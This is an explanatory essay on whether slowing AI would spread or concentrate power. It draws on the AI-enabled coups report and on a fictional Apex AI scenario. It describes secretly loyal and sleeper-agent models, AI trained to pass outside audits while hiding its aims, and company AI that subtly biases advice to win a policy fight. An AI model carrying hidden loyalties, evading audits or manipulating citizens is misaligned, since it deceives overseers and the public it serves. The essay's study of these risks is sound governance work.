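# Would slowing AI reduce or increase the concentration of power?

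## What a slowdown is and why it bears on who holds power

Slowing AI means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI systems become more capable. Proposals range from one company waiting a few months before its next large training run to a treaty that stops the most advanced work everywhere. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily halts the development of more capable AI. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

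Most advocates of a slowdown worry about losing control of AI. But a slowdown also affects which people end up with power over others, and opinions differ on how. Some expect fast progress to let a few people seize control before anyone can respond. Others answer that somebody has to enforce a slowdown, and that the authority to do so would give a few people too much power.

### What drives the pace

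Compute is the stock of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, on which developers train and run AI. It is expensive and bulky, and a few companies control most of it. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Control is therefore already quite concentrated, without any slowdown. This concentration is also why many enforcement plans start from chips, which inspectors can count.

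Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give the same capability for less compute, and it is much harder to observe from outside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 10) to catch up with a leader who has stopped. At eight months each, that takes a little over two years, or between about seventeen months and nearly four years across the confidence interval. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years at the eight-month rate. A pause would probably also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have fewer chips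 for experiments.

Compute also increases a model's capability after training. James Tillman described this in November 2026 in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies explosive AI progress. Some models, he wrote, keep improving as the user applies more compute to a single task, far past the amounts involved in training. The effect may so far hold only in some domains. Where it holds, a person who can pay for a thousand times as much compute as someone else gets more capability from the same model.

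An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do the research to build better AI systems. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" for the same thing, in contrast to a gradual "soft takeoff". It helps to distinguish takeoff from explosion, because an intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a fast takeoff, which is defined by its pace.

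Pace matters for power because faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger capability gap, the difference between what two developers' best systems can do. Suppose the front runner is six months ahead. At an ordinary pace, the runner-up's systems are half a year's progress worse, which rivals can tolerate. If automated research makes both developers ten times faster, the lead is still six months, but five years of ordinary progress now separate their systems.

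### Power and its levels

Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power becomes more concentrated as a few people become more able to get what they want over everyone else's resistance. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme form: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, that actor or group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These conditions can be met without a sudden seizure of power, and Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, stressed gradual routes in an interview with Qureshi.

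Concentration can happen at four levels, each with its own checks:

- Within a company, a chief executive depends on a board and on senior staff.
- Among companies, competitors limit what any one of them can demand.
- Within a state, a head of government needs generals, intelligence services and officials, and in the longer run a population that works and serves in the army.
- Among states, rivals can apply economic or military pressure.

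AI threatens the checks on leaders in companies and states in much the same way, because loyal AI systems could do the work that leaders now need other people to do.

A measure that spreads power at one level can concentrate it at another. If a government merged its country's AI companies into a single national project, no chief executive could dominate the others, but the head of government would have a power that no predecessor had. Similarly, a law that slows one country's AI companies may limit their power over its citizens but also let a rival state pull ahead.

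### The argument from speed

The case for slowing AI in order to protect the distribution of power runs as follows.

1. Fast AI progress opens large capability gaps between the leader and everyone else.
2. Boards, courts, legislatures and rival states respond slowly.
3. A small group with far stronger AI can therefore act before anyone checks it, and can then keep the others from catching up.
4. So slowing AI progress makes such a seizure of control less likely.

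The worry that AI could concentrate power is older than today's AI systems. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom thought one might arise if a single agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and used that lead to hold others back. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

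The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which in turn depends mainly on the speed of the transition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about that part of Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if there were an abrupt change in which kinds of resources matter. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. That would check the company but strengthen whoever took the assets, presumably a state.

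In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one group could gain a decisive advantage over the rest even if AI progresses gradually. The argument is thin support because it relies on historical analogies, and Kokotajlo promised a significantly improved version after feedback from Christiano and others. But if it is right, turning a fast takeoff into a slow one would not be enough to remove that danger.

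Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the plainest statement of premise 2, that an intelligence explosion would force people to make decisions much faster than their institutions were designed to handle. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The extra time from a slowdown would therefore do little good unless people used it to develop those remedies.

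### The argument from enforcement

The opposing case starts from what a slowdown needs in order to work.

1. A slowdown must bind developers and states that would rather carry on.
2. Binding them takes monitoring and, in the last resort, force.
3. Whoever controls the monitoring and the force gains power over everyone else, perhaps including the power to decide who may build or use the strongest systems.
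4. So an effective slowdown concentrates power.

The Intelligence Curse argues that locking AI down, pausing it or centralising it all require a "dramatic concentration of power". Bostrom had already described the danger of this in 2005. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but a bad singleton, a single authority over the whole world, leaves no other states to do so. Yet the same note also offers some support for the opposing view, because a singleton that people set up in advance might share benefits more fairly than one created by the winner of a technological race.

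Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every lab sees the need to slow down but would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example of two countries for which this is false. A country that races alone to superintelligence faces a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on its own terms. If neither country races, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world order is a compromise between what the two would want.

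If extinction is worth 0, the country's own order 1 and the in-between order *m*, then racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9*m*. A country therefore does better to hold back when its rival does, as long as *m* is above 5/9. If the in-between order is worth the average of the country's own order and its rival's, this holds whenever the rival's order is worth more than 1/9. Two such countries need assurance that the other will hold back more than they need enforcement. Restraint breaks down between governments that regard each other's victory as nearly as bad as extinction. Carlsmith stresses that it also breaks down when one side does not believe in the danger and races anyway. In that case the argument does need its premise about force.

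On premise 2, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that societies regularly hold back valuable technologies without anything like a world government. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic manipulation, even though it might make them more competitive and, to Grace's knowledge, no explicit agreement among them forbids it. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies. Ordinary national law and shared disapproval restrained these technologies, but it is unclear whether they could restrain AI, given its commercial and military rewards.

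Premise 3 depends on where the enforcement happens. Carlsmith argues that within a country, the body that says "stop" and "go" need not own what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. Rival states have no comparable neutral party to regulate them. Inspectors may need to see an American system's most sensitive methods to judge whether it is safe, and the US government would expect those methods to leak to the Chinese government if China helped staff the inspectorate. Carlsmith thinks this pushes governments towards a single shared project or one dominant power that imposes the rules. Such concentration is his most salient worry about slowing AI, though he also thinks a slowdown could give societies time to preserve their checks and balances.

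### Five ways to slow down

The two arguments can both be right, because a slowdown could remove one route to concentrated power and open another. How much it does each depends a good deal on its form. The forms differ first in how they affect the leader's advantage over its rivals.

- One developer slows alone. Its lead shrinks month by month, and a wait longer than the lead hands first place to a rival.
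- Everyone freezes in place. Each lead stays as it stood on the day of the freeze, along with whatever inequality existed then.
- A ceiling stops the front runners at a certain level of capability while the rest continue. The lead falls towards zero as the others arrive.
- A speed limit holds every developer to the same slow rate. The capability gap stays roughly constant, while the lead in months grows, because the runner-up needs longer to cover the same ground.
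- A developer delays release while development continues. Its lead over rivals stays intact or grows, and the gap between insiders and the public widens.

Carlsmith calls slowing alone while still ahead "burning a lead". In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) argues with mock precision that a West two years ahead of China should ideally pause for 1.9999 years, but admits that nobody may know how large the lead is.

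A 2026 forum post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, proposes a speed limit under which about as much progress as AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years. One commenter replied that the right rate is as hard to find as the right moment to pause, and that governments could enforce a pause more easily because it is simpler.

Delayed release holds back public access while capabilities keep advancing, so it is not strictly a slowdown, though it can look like restraint from outside. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His calculation concerns the interests of people now alive. It does not address who controls the finished system during the pause, which is the important question for the distribution of power.

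### The 2023 debate and Pope's essay

In March 2023, 30,000 people signed a letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of AI systems, according to the introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week*. That September, the online forum of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, hosted a debate on the idea. Most contributors argued about safety, but Quintin Pope argued about power in *AI Is Centralizing By Default, Let's Not Make It Worse*.

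Pope gave two reasons why AI centralises power even without regulation. Developers can control AIs far more thoroughly than anyone controls people, because they choose the training data, set the rewards and can rerun any test. Capability also grows with scale, which favours the rich. Governments, corporations and wealthy individuals will therefore be able to buy intelligence that is loyal to them. But running a trained model costs far less than training it, so a skill, once learned, can spread cheaply, which works against centralisation. Pope therefore counted rules that entrench unequal access to the best AI among the most dangerous.

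On this view, regulation can either reduce or increase centralisation. A pause that bound all the leading labs equally would very likely reduce it, because others could catch up, but one that bound only half of them would probably increase it, because the rest would pull further ahead. Pope guessed, more tentatively, that slower hardware progress would also reduce centralisation, since large organisations get much of their advantage from compute.

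Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that a pause might drag on indefinitely and need ever more draconian international pressure to sustain. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that voters would drop a ban on AI once it affected their laptops. He added that California has all but banned house-building without becoming a police state. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a world government, but it is weaker against a smaller danger that Pope had in mind, a national panel with wide discretion over who may adapt AI to which purpose. Such a panel could veto any use it disliked, so control of it would become politically valuable. Pope wanted to confine any such panel to specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly as possible and judged by objective measures,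 so that capturing it would bring little political gain.

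## The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups and why speed matters

Pope feared that someone might capture the body that regulates AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a more direct danger, that a few people who already control powerful AI could use it in place of human supporters to seize a state illegitimately. Forethought published the report in April 2025, and Tom Davidson has discussed it at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* and the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). The second interview also appeared, with a transcript, as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

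The report is mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems). It does not estimate how many of these people would want to seize power. Davidson said he would be very surprised if anyone were already planning a coup. He expects people to seek a little more control at a time, justifying each step. The report considers AI that would surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, which is far beyond what existed in April 2025.

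### Why a coup needs people

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though rarely in mature democracies. Some took very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but they succeeded only because the rest of the army stood aside.

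On AXRP, Davidson explained this with Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, so they back whoever they expect to win, which depends on what they think the other soldiers will do. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution, and this expectation sustains itself. A coup therefore needs some people to help actively and many more to go along with it.

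South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, an evidently well-prepared military tried to stop all political activity and control the media. The National Assembly still managed to meet and vote against martial law, crowds protested in Seoul, and Yoon backed down within hours. Greitens (2024), in *The Global Consequences of Yoon’s Martial Law Gambit*, thought Yoon might also have seriously damaged the alliance with the United States.

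Yoon was president and commanded the armed forces, but he still needed soldiers and officials to silence the parliament and the press. It is hard to say how much reluctance, confusion and public opposition each contributed to his failure, but his plan depended at every stage on people who could hesitate. If machines that obeyed only the president had been stationed outside the parliament, the legislators could still have objected, but they could not have benefited from soldiers' doubts.

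Davidson sees a sharp change once AI can fully replace people in government and the armed forces. While AI only makes officials and soldiers more productive, a leader still needs them to work with it. After full replacement, a leader could do without their consent, and strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A coup would require only part of the army to be automated, as long as the rest did not intervene.

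### AI loyal to institutional leaders

A government could remove the human check by deploying AI that openly obeys its leader, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. A head of state could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as soldiers do. The developers might then train it to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first when they conflict. This is partly a hard design problem, because nobody has worked out what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about what is legal.

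Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but was not written with robot armies in mind. Reading it line by line, he could not be confident that it forbids an army of robots loyal to the president. He thought this route to a coup could succeed by itself, without a superhuman AI strategist, because the leader would act openly and claim a legitimate reason.

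Rapid progress makes this risk worse because it pressures governments to deploy AI systems before they have settled the rules. If AI speeds up weapons research, an army that waits a year to test its systems falls much further behind its rivals than it would today. Its government is then more likely to accept systems with weak legal safeguards, especially during a war or an international crisis. If progress were slower, an army that waited would fall less far behind. But this works only if rival armies slow down too, because a country that slows down alone has even more reason to rush the systems it already has into service.

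A slowdown also doesn't solve the problem of singular loyalty. As Davidson said in the Cognitive Revolution interview, the risk remains even if freely available models are as good as the best private ones, because a government still chooses whom its own machines obey. A leader who replaces officials with obedient AI over twenty years ends up in the same position as one who does it in two. The extra years help only if legislatures and courts use them to set limits.

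### Secret loyalties

AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company whose AI systems have taken over the company's research. That person could have each generation of systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until armies and governments deploy systems that have that loyalty.

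Researchers have built simple precursors, known as sleeper agents. One such model writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. It does not judge for itself when to act, and the report describes the deception that developers could train into AI in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The evidence so far shows that AI can have hidden behaviour, but not that anyone could make a hidden loyalty persist reliably through several generations of AI and into military equipment. Davidson himself raised this doubt on AXRP, saying that it may be very hard to give one person secret control of military AI because armed forces use many specialised systems from different contractors and their own staff check the designs.

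Speed matters here mostly because it makes auditing harder. An auditor needs AI roughly as capable as the developer's to find what the developer's AI has hidden, and faster research widens the gap between the two. Faster progress also leaves less time for tests to improve before governments rely on the systems. Davidson imagined a company that trains a secretly loyal model. Five years later, someone invents a better test and runs it on a stored copy. The prospect of exposure deters a company if five years is short compared with its plans, but much less if it expects to be beyond anyone's control within one year.

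He suggested that companies send a copy of each model to a secure store so others could examine it later with better methods. He also thought that for most of an intelligence explosion, a company's own AI might advise against the attempt because it "might get caught".

Some of the danger comes from automation rather than speed. A company with no human researchers has few potential witnesses, however slowly it works. A slowdown that kept people involved in AI research would therefore do more to guard against secret loyalties than one that only reduced the rate of progress.

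### Exclusive access

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies have widely deployed AI. Exclusive access, where a few people can use powerful AI capabilities while others have none or weaker ones, could be dangerous earlier. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson imagined senior executives or politicians diverting 1% of a project's compute to working out how to gain power. Millions of superintelligent systems might then work on it, each doing a month's research every day, before anyone outside had noticed a risk.

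Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI systems to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers may fall, because costs are rising, because the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the rest, and because governments may merge projects. At the remaining developers, fewer people may be able to use the best systems. Companies restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff, but a chief executive can demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, the company also has less reason to give human researchers access.

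Davidson and colleagues report trends both towards and away from concentration, but consider the pressures towards it stronger. When they wrote, the cost of developing a frontier model was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but the compute needed for any given level of performance was falling slightly faster. Fewer organisations could therefore afford to develop frontier models, though more could afford to match them a year or two later. One dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups before 2020 and more than twenty after.

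Speed affects exclusive access more directly than it affects the other two risks. Developers use their models internally for a few months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. At that year's pace of progress, the delay left the public only slightly behind. If research ran ten times faster, the same delay would put insiders years of ordinary progress ahead of everyone else. A company might wait even longer if it thought the model too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

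Exclusive access also makes the other two risks worse. A head of state could use the best AI adviser to help argue for an obedient army, and a chief executive with the best AI researchers could hide a loyalty that nobody else could find. On AXRP, Davidson called it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in important institutions. Without such systems, someone would have to build overwhelming weapons from scratch, which requires much stronger assumptions about what superintelligence can do.

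### What a three-month lead is worth

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that one developer stays three months ahead of the next. The capability gap, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace, is then

gap = lead × speed of research,

where a speed of 1 is the ordinary pace. The same multiplication gives the amount of progress that takes place while a public body responds. The table uses three real timespans. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about 20 months from its creation to its report. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. A US presidential term lasts four years.

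| Calendar time | Progress at the usual speed | At 3 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Inquiry of 20 months | 20 months | 5 years | almost 17 years |
| Law of 40 months | 40 months | 10 years | 33 years |
| Presidential term of 4 years | 4 years | 12 years | 40 years |

The three-month lead is shorter than the inquiry, the legislative process or the term, however fast AI advances. The runner-up would reach the leader's starting level long before the law took effect. Faster progress lets the leader do more during those three months and makes the law more outdated when it arrives. At the usual pace, legislators regulate systems a little over three years newer than those they studied. At ten times that pace, the systems have advanced by what would usually take 33 years.

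Davidson expects the risk of AI-enabled coups to emerge and be resolved, one way or the other, within a four-year period. Voters might therefore get no election during that time, he said in a Cognitive Revolution interview. Politicians would still have some reason to behave well because they would expect to face voters later, but that incentive is weak for a leader who expects to be able to ignore the next election.

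The 30-month gap depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the runner-up eventually speeds up too. Suppose the leader automates its research and immediately becomes ten times faster, and the runner-up does the same three months later. During those three months, the leader makes 30 months of progress and the runner-up makes three. The gap grows from three months to 30 and then stays there, because both now move at the same pace. If the runner-up never speeds up, perhaps because it cannot get enough chips, the gap grows by nine months every month and passes nine years within a year. If the runner-up copies or steals the leader's methods, the gap is smaller than 30 months.

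The timing of a slowdown also matters. If governments return both developers to the ordinary pace after the leader has pulled ahead by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at that pace, the gap in progress remains. As under any speed limit, the lead in time grows, here from three months to two and a half years. Public bodies gain time to respond, but the leader keeps its advantage for longer. A slowdown that starts before research accelerates prevents most of the gap from opening. Governments that wait for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would also need to close the gap, for example by making the leader stop while others catch up or making it share access to its systems.

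Finally, the calculation measures the size of an advantage, not whether it gives anyone control. A company whose AI is 30 months ahead of its rivals' may earn far more money without being able to defeat an army. To turn the advantage into control, its leaders would need factories, weapons, access to military computers or a government willing to deploy their systems. Some of these take months or years to acquire, even with excellent advice. The argument from speed is strongest where better software alone gives power, as in hacking, and weakest where someone first has to build a lot of machinery.

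### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Forethought takes seriously the possibility that AI research could run at ten times its usual speed. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That would average nine times the usual pace. In that case, a rival four months behind would face a gap about as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which were released about three years apart. Extra chips and better chip designs could add to this. But the estimate leaves a 60% chance that software would bring less progress than that.

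*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the argument from AI to technology in general. They argue that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Human research effort grows slowly because raising and educating a scientist takes decades. AI research effort grows much faster because developers keep adding chips and finding ways to get more out of each one, and they can copy a trained system immediately. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total starts to grow at the faster rate. Discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth in effort to more than make up for that.

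A century of progress in five years would be twenty times the historical pace, or eighty years of progress in a single presidential term. This is a bolder claim than Davidson's about software, because a lot of technology depends on physical experiments and construction, which faster thinking does little to shorten. But even Davidson's smaller jump could change the distribution of power, because it would produce large gaps in hacking, planning and AI research.

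### Davidson's estimate of the risk

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10%. Without AI, he would have put the chance of a coup at around 2%, based on political trends alone. He attributed the difference to his expectation of fast AI progress and to American politics in mid-2025, when he saw a lack of interest in regulating AI companies and thought Congress and the courts were doing a poor job of constraining the president.

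He gave no number for the next five years but thought there was some risk. He thought so only because automated research might cause an intelligence explosion, which suggests that nearly all of the short-term danger depends on speed. Over 30 years speed matters less, because even gradual progress could eventually produce machines that replace soldiers.

On AXRP he gave the same 10% for the United States, called it "very made up" and explained roughly how he got there. He thinks some steps are likely, such as very few companies developing superintelligence and their leaders wanting somewhat more power. He gave about 40% each to two other steps, that someone decides to do something egregious and that the attempt then works. Together these make 16%, and the likelier steps lower it further. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the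 government and the two chances add up. The estimate is one informed person's judgement, and it is useful mainly because it shows where a reader might disagree. Someone who gave each of the two uncertain steps a 10% chance would end up at 1% or less.

### Objections and replies

Research may speed up much less than one would expect from the number of AI researchers, because they would share a limited stock of chips and some experiments take a long time however many researchers there are. Rivals can also narrow the gap by working out the leader's methods, hiring its employees or stealing its models. Davidson replies partly by pointing to spending on AI development, which he said in the Cognitive Revolution interview was roughly tripling each year. If the next step costs a trillion dollars, perhaps only one or two companies can afford it, and a rival that spends a hundredth as much will be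 well behind even if research never accelerates. Bottlenecks therefore weaken his argument about exclusive access considerably. They weaken his argument about singular loyalty, which concerns obedient government AI, only a little, because it doesn't depend on a large gap.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different doubt. A company that trains a secretly loyal AI has learned that AI can hide its aims, so its leaders should worry that the AI is deceiving them too and will keep for itself any power it wins. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence about its own system. It could train the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, more sophisticated tests out of the training. He added that companies that already deploy AI despite some risk that it has its own aims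 may not worry much about this risk either. But he conceded that a usurper would have to spread the AI through the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, and that fear of misaligned AI would discourage this.

Many people want to slow AI down so that researchers have time to make it reliably do what its controllers intend. If the researchers succeed, would-be usurpers can also trust their AI. When Filan put a similar point to him, Davidson accepted that the risk of a coup would rise if everyone knew that researchers had solved this problem. Using the extra time to make AI obedient therefore protects the distribution of power only if people also use some of it to decide whom AI should obey.

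People who already hold power would probably resist a coup, since they would lose their position. A government can break up a company or take it over, generals can refuse equipment they do not trust, and a board can dismiss its chief executive. Davidson admitted that it is "a bit of a stretch" to suppose that one company could dominate the economy without powerful opponents pushing back. But Davidson and colleagues note that antitrust cases often last many years, new legislation can also take years, and blocking a political measure is often much easier than starting one. A company that supplies much of a country's wealth and military strength could also threaten to stop supplying them, or win the head of state over as an ally.

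Resistance works best where several people already hold power. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia because their leaders start from such a strong position. He also thinks danger remains after a government stops a company, since the head of state may then gain exclusive access instead. He is more hopeful about acting early. While progress is still slow enough for today's institutions to supervise the handover, governments and companies could hand work over to AI that obeys the law and reports suspicious conduct to several people. The AI would then help keep power balanced when progress speeds up. He thinks such a society could be much more resistant to coups than today's democracies. This depends on people choosing the right systems before they need them, which is a reason to want the early part of the transition to go slowly.

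### Safeguards that take time

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A company that wanted to could adopt some of them within months:

- It can write rules against helping with coups into its contracts with governments and into its model specification, the document that describes how its AI should behave.
- It can report what its strongest internal models are capable of and how it uses its compute.
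- It can give its board, its employees, outside auditors and several parts of government the same capabilities that its leaders have.
- It can put a monitor on every model, so that nobody, including the chief executive, has an AI that will do anything at all.

Others need research, new staff, legislation or changes in how armies buy equipment:

- Researchers have to develop tests that find a hidden loyalty even when a skilled developer has tried to conceal it. Davidson said that very few people were working on this.
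- Companies have to secure their training process against their own senior executives. In 2025 he said that no leading company had yet done so.
- Legislatures and government departments have to hire people who can understand and oversee frontier developers.
- Governments have to turn the voluntary measures into law or into conditions of purchase.
- Armies have to buy AI from several independent suppliers and divide command of it, so that no single person directs enough machines for a coup.

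The rules also need careful thought, because even requiring AI to always obey the law may not be safe. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. If AI runs the army and the civil service, its training will settle in advance how both respond when a region tries to secede or when the courts and the president disagree. Davidson agreed that even a nuanced version of the rule might lock in too much. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the rules against a very large number of unusual cases, which is hard to do during an arms race.

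*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that leaders might remove safeguards that get in their way, and adds that badly executed plans could backfire. Davidson and colleagues accept that removal is a real risk. They reply that no one person can cancel government oversight or contract terms that the technology itself enforces, and that leaders may never form the ambition to seize power if no clear opportunity arises. The second argument is plausible for people who drift towards power, but it applies less to someone who has already decided to seize it.

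The report also advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger could give the project a lead of many years and leave no outside developer with the expertise to check its systems. Davidson was less absolute on AXRP, where he said a very carefully designed national project might be safer than the situation in 2025, because so little then constrained companies or the president. He said several regulated developers would be safer still, and that even two would bring much of the benefit, because each could audit the other's AI and an army could use both. A government that slowed AI by merging its developers would gain time to build other safeguards but lose the protection of having more than one developer.

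## Power concentration without a sudden takeoff in the Apex AI scenario

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, has also written a scenario in which a few people come to dominate the world without ever openly seizing power. The scenario is part of her 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration. Its companies and institutions are fictional, and Hadshar stresses that events could go many other ways.

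### From 2029 to 2035

In 2029, a US company called Apex AI builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors, including some in China, start their own within months. The US government fears that China's industrial base will help it overtake the US, so it merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the council's nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

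By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Only people with connections to the council or the large AI companies can use the most advanced AI. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked. Those models run on Apex's systems, which favour Apex too subtly for weaker AI to detect. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers, usually weaker Apex or Paradox models, hear persuasive arguments for the merger, and the president's proposal fails.

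In the scenario, the US economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. The executives' AI drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and filters the news. The executives could take over the council outright but do not need to.

The story opens with an intelligence explosion, but many of the later steps could happen without one.

| Year | Step | Would it happen at a slower pace? |
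|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex automates AI research and its capabilities leap ahead | No, the leap is the intelligence explosion |
| 2029 | The government merges all US AI development | Possibly, since rivalry with China could prompt it at any pace |
| 2029 | Apex wins three seats and supplies the council's AI | Possibly, but a smaller capability gap would give Apex less to bargain with |
| 2032 | AI companies provide most tax revenue as jobs disappear | Yes, but probably over decades |
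| 2032 | Only insiders can use the strongest AI | Yes, with a smaller advantage over everyone else |
| 2032 | Biased AI advice defeats the president's proposal | Yes, if officials and citizens rely on a few companies' AI |
| 2035 | The US economy triples while others stagnate | No, this takes growth of about 20% a year |
| 2035 | Executives filter what everyone else knows | Yes |

In her interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar divided the dangers in a similar way. She said it would take a very large intelligence explosion before one company could secretly build a robot army and take over the world. The economic routes to concentrated power would come late and could follow a long period of gradual change. Distorted information might matter more in a slower world, because turning an advantage in knowledge into power takes time.

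She also conceded that she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, which helps the case for slowing AI. But she doesn't find that pace plausible, because she expects AI to speed up technological change a good deal even without an explosion. By her account, a slowdown that kept change near its historical pace would remove much of the danger, but one that only turned an explosion into rapid progress would leave open most of the slower routes to concentrated power.

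### Work as a source of leverage

Workers can no longer bargain by striking once AI can do their jobs, and Hadshar expects AI to do nearly everything of economic value. AI would also make money easier to turn into power. Someone who wants a million workers today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them and organise them. With AI, that person would mostly need to pay for more compute.

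Governments could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, and Hadshar expects some redistribution. But people who live on payments from the state depend on its goodwill, because they have no work to withhold if it treats them badly.

As with a leader who gradually replaces officials, a slower pace would not prevent this loss of leverage, but it could change what happens before workers lose it. Hadshar thinks manual work may become more valuable while AI takes over office work, so many workers could have more leverage for a time and use it to win stronger institutions. A pause after AI had learned office work, but before robots could do manual work, would lengthen that period.

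### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Governments have a financial interest in healthy, educated citizens, who work and pay taxes. That interest would weaken if AI companies provided nearly all the revenue. States that depend on oil or diamonds for revenue similarly tend to exploit or neglect their people, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Hadshar gave rough figures for oil's share of government revenue: 90% in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway, which remains a healthy democracy.

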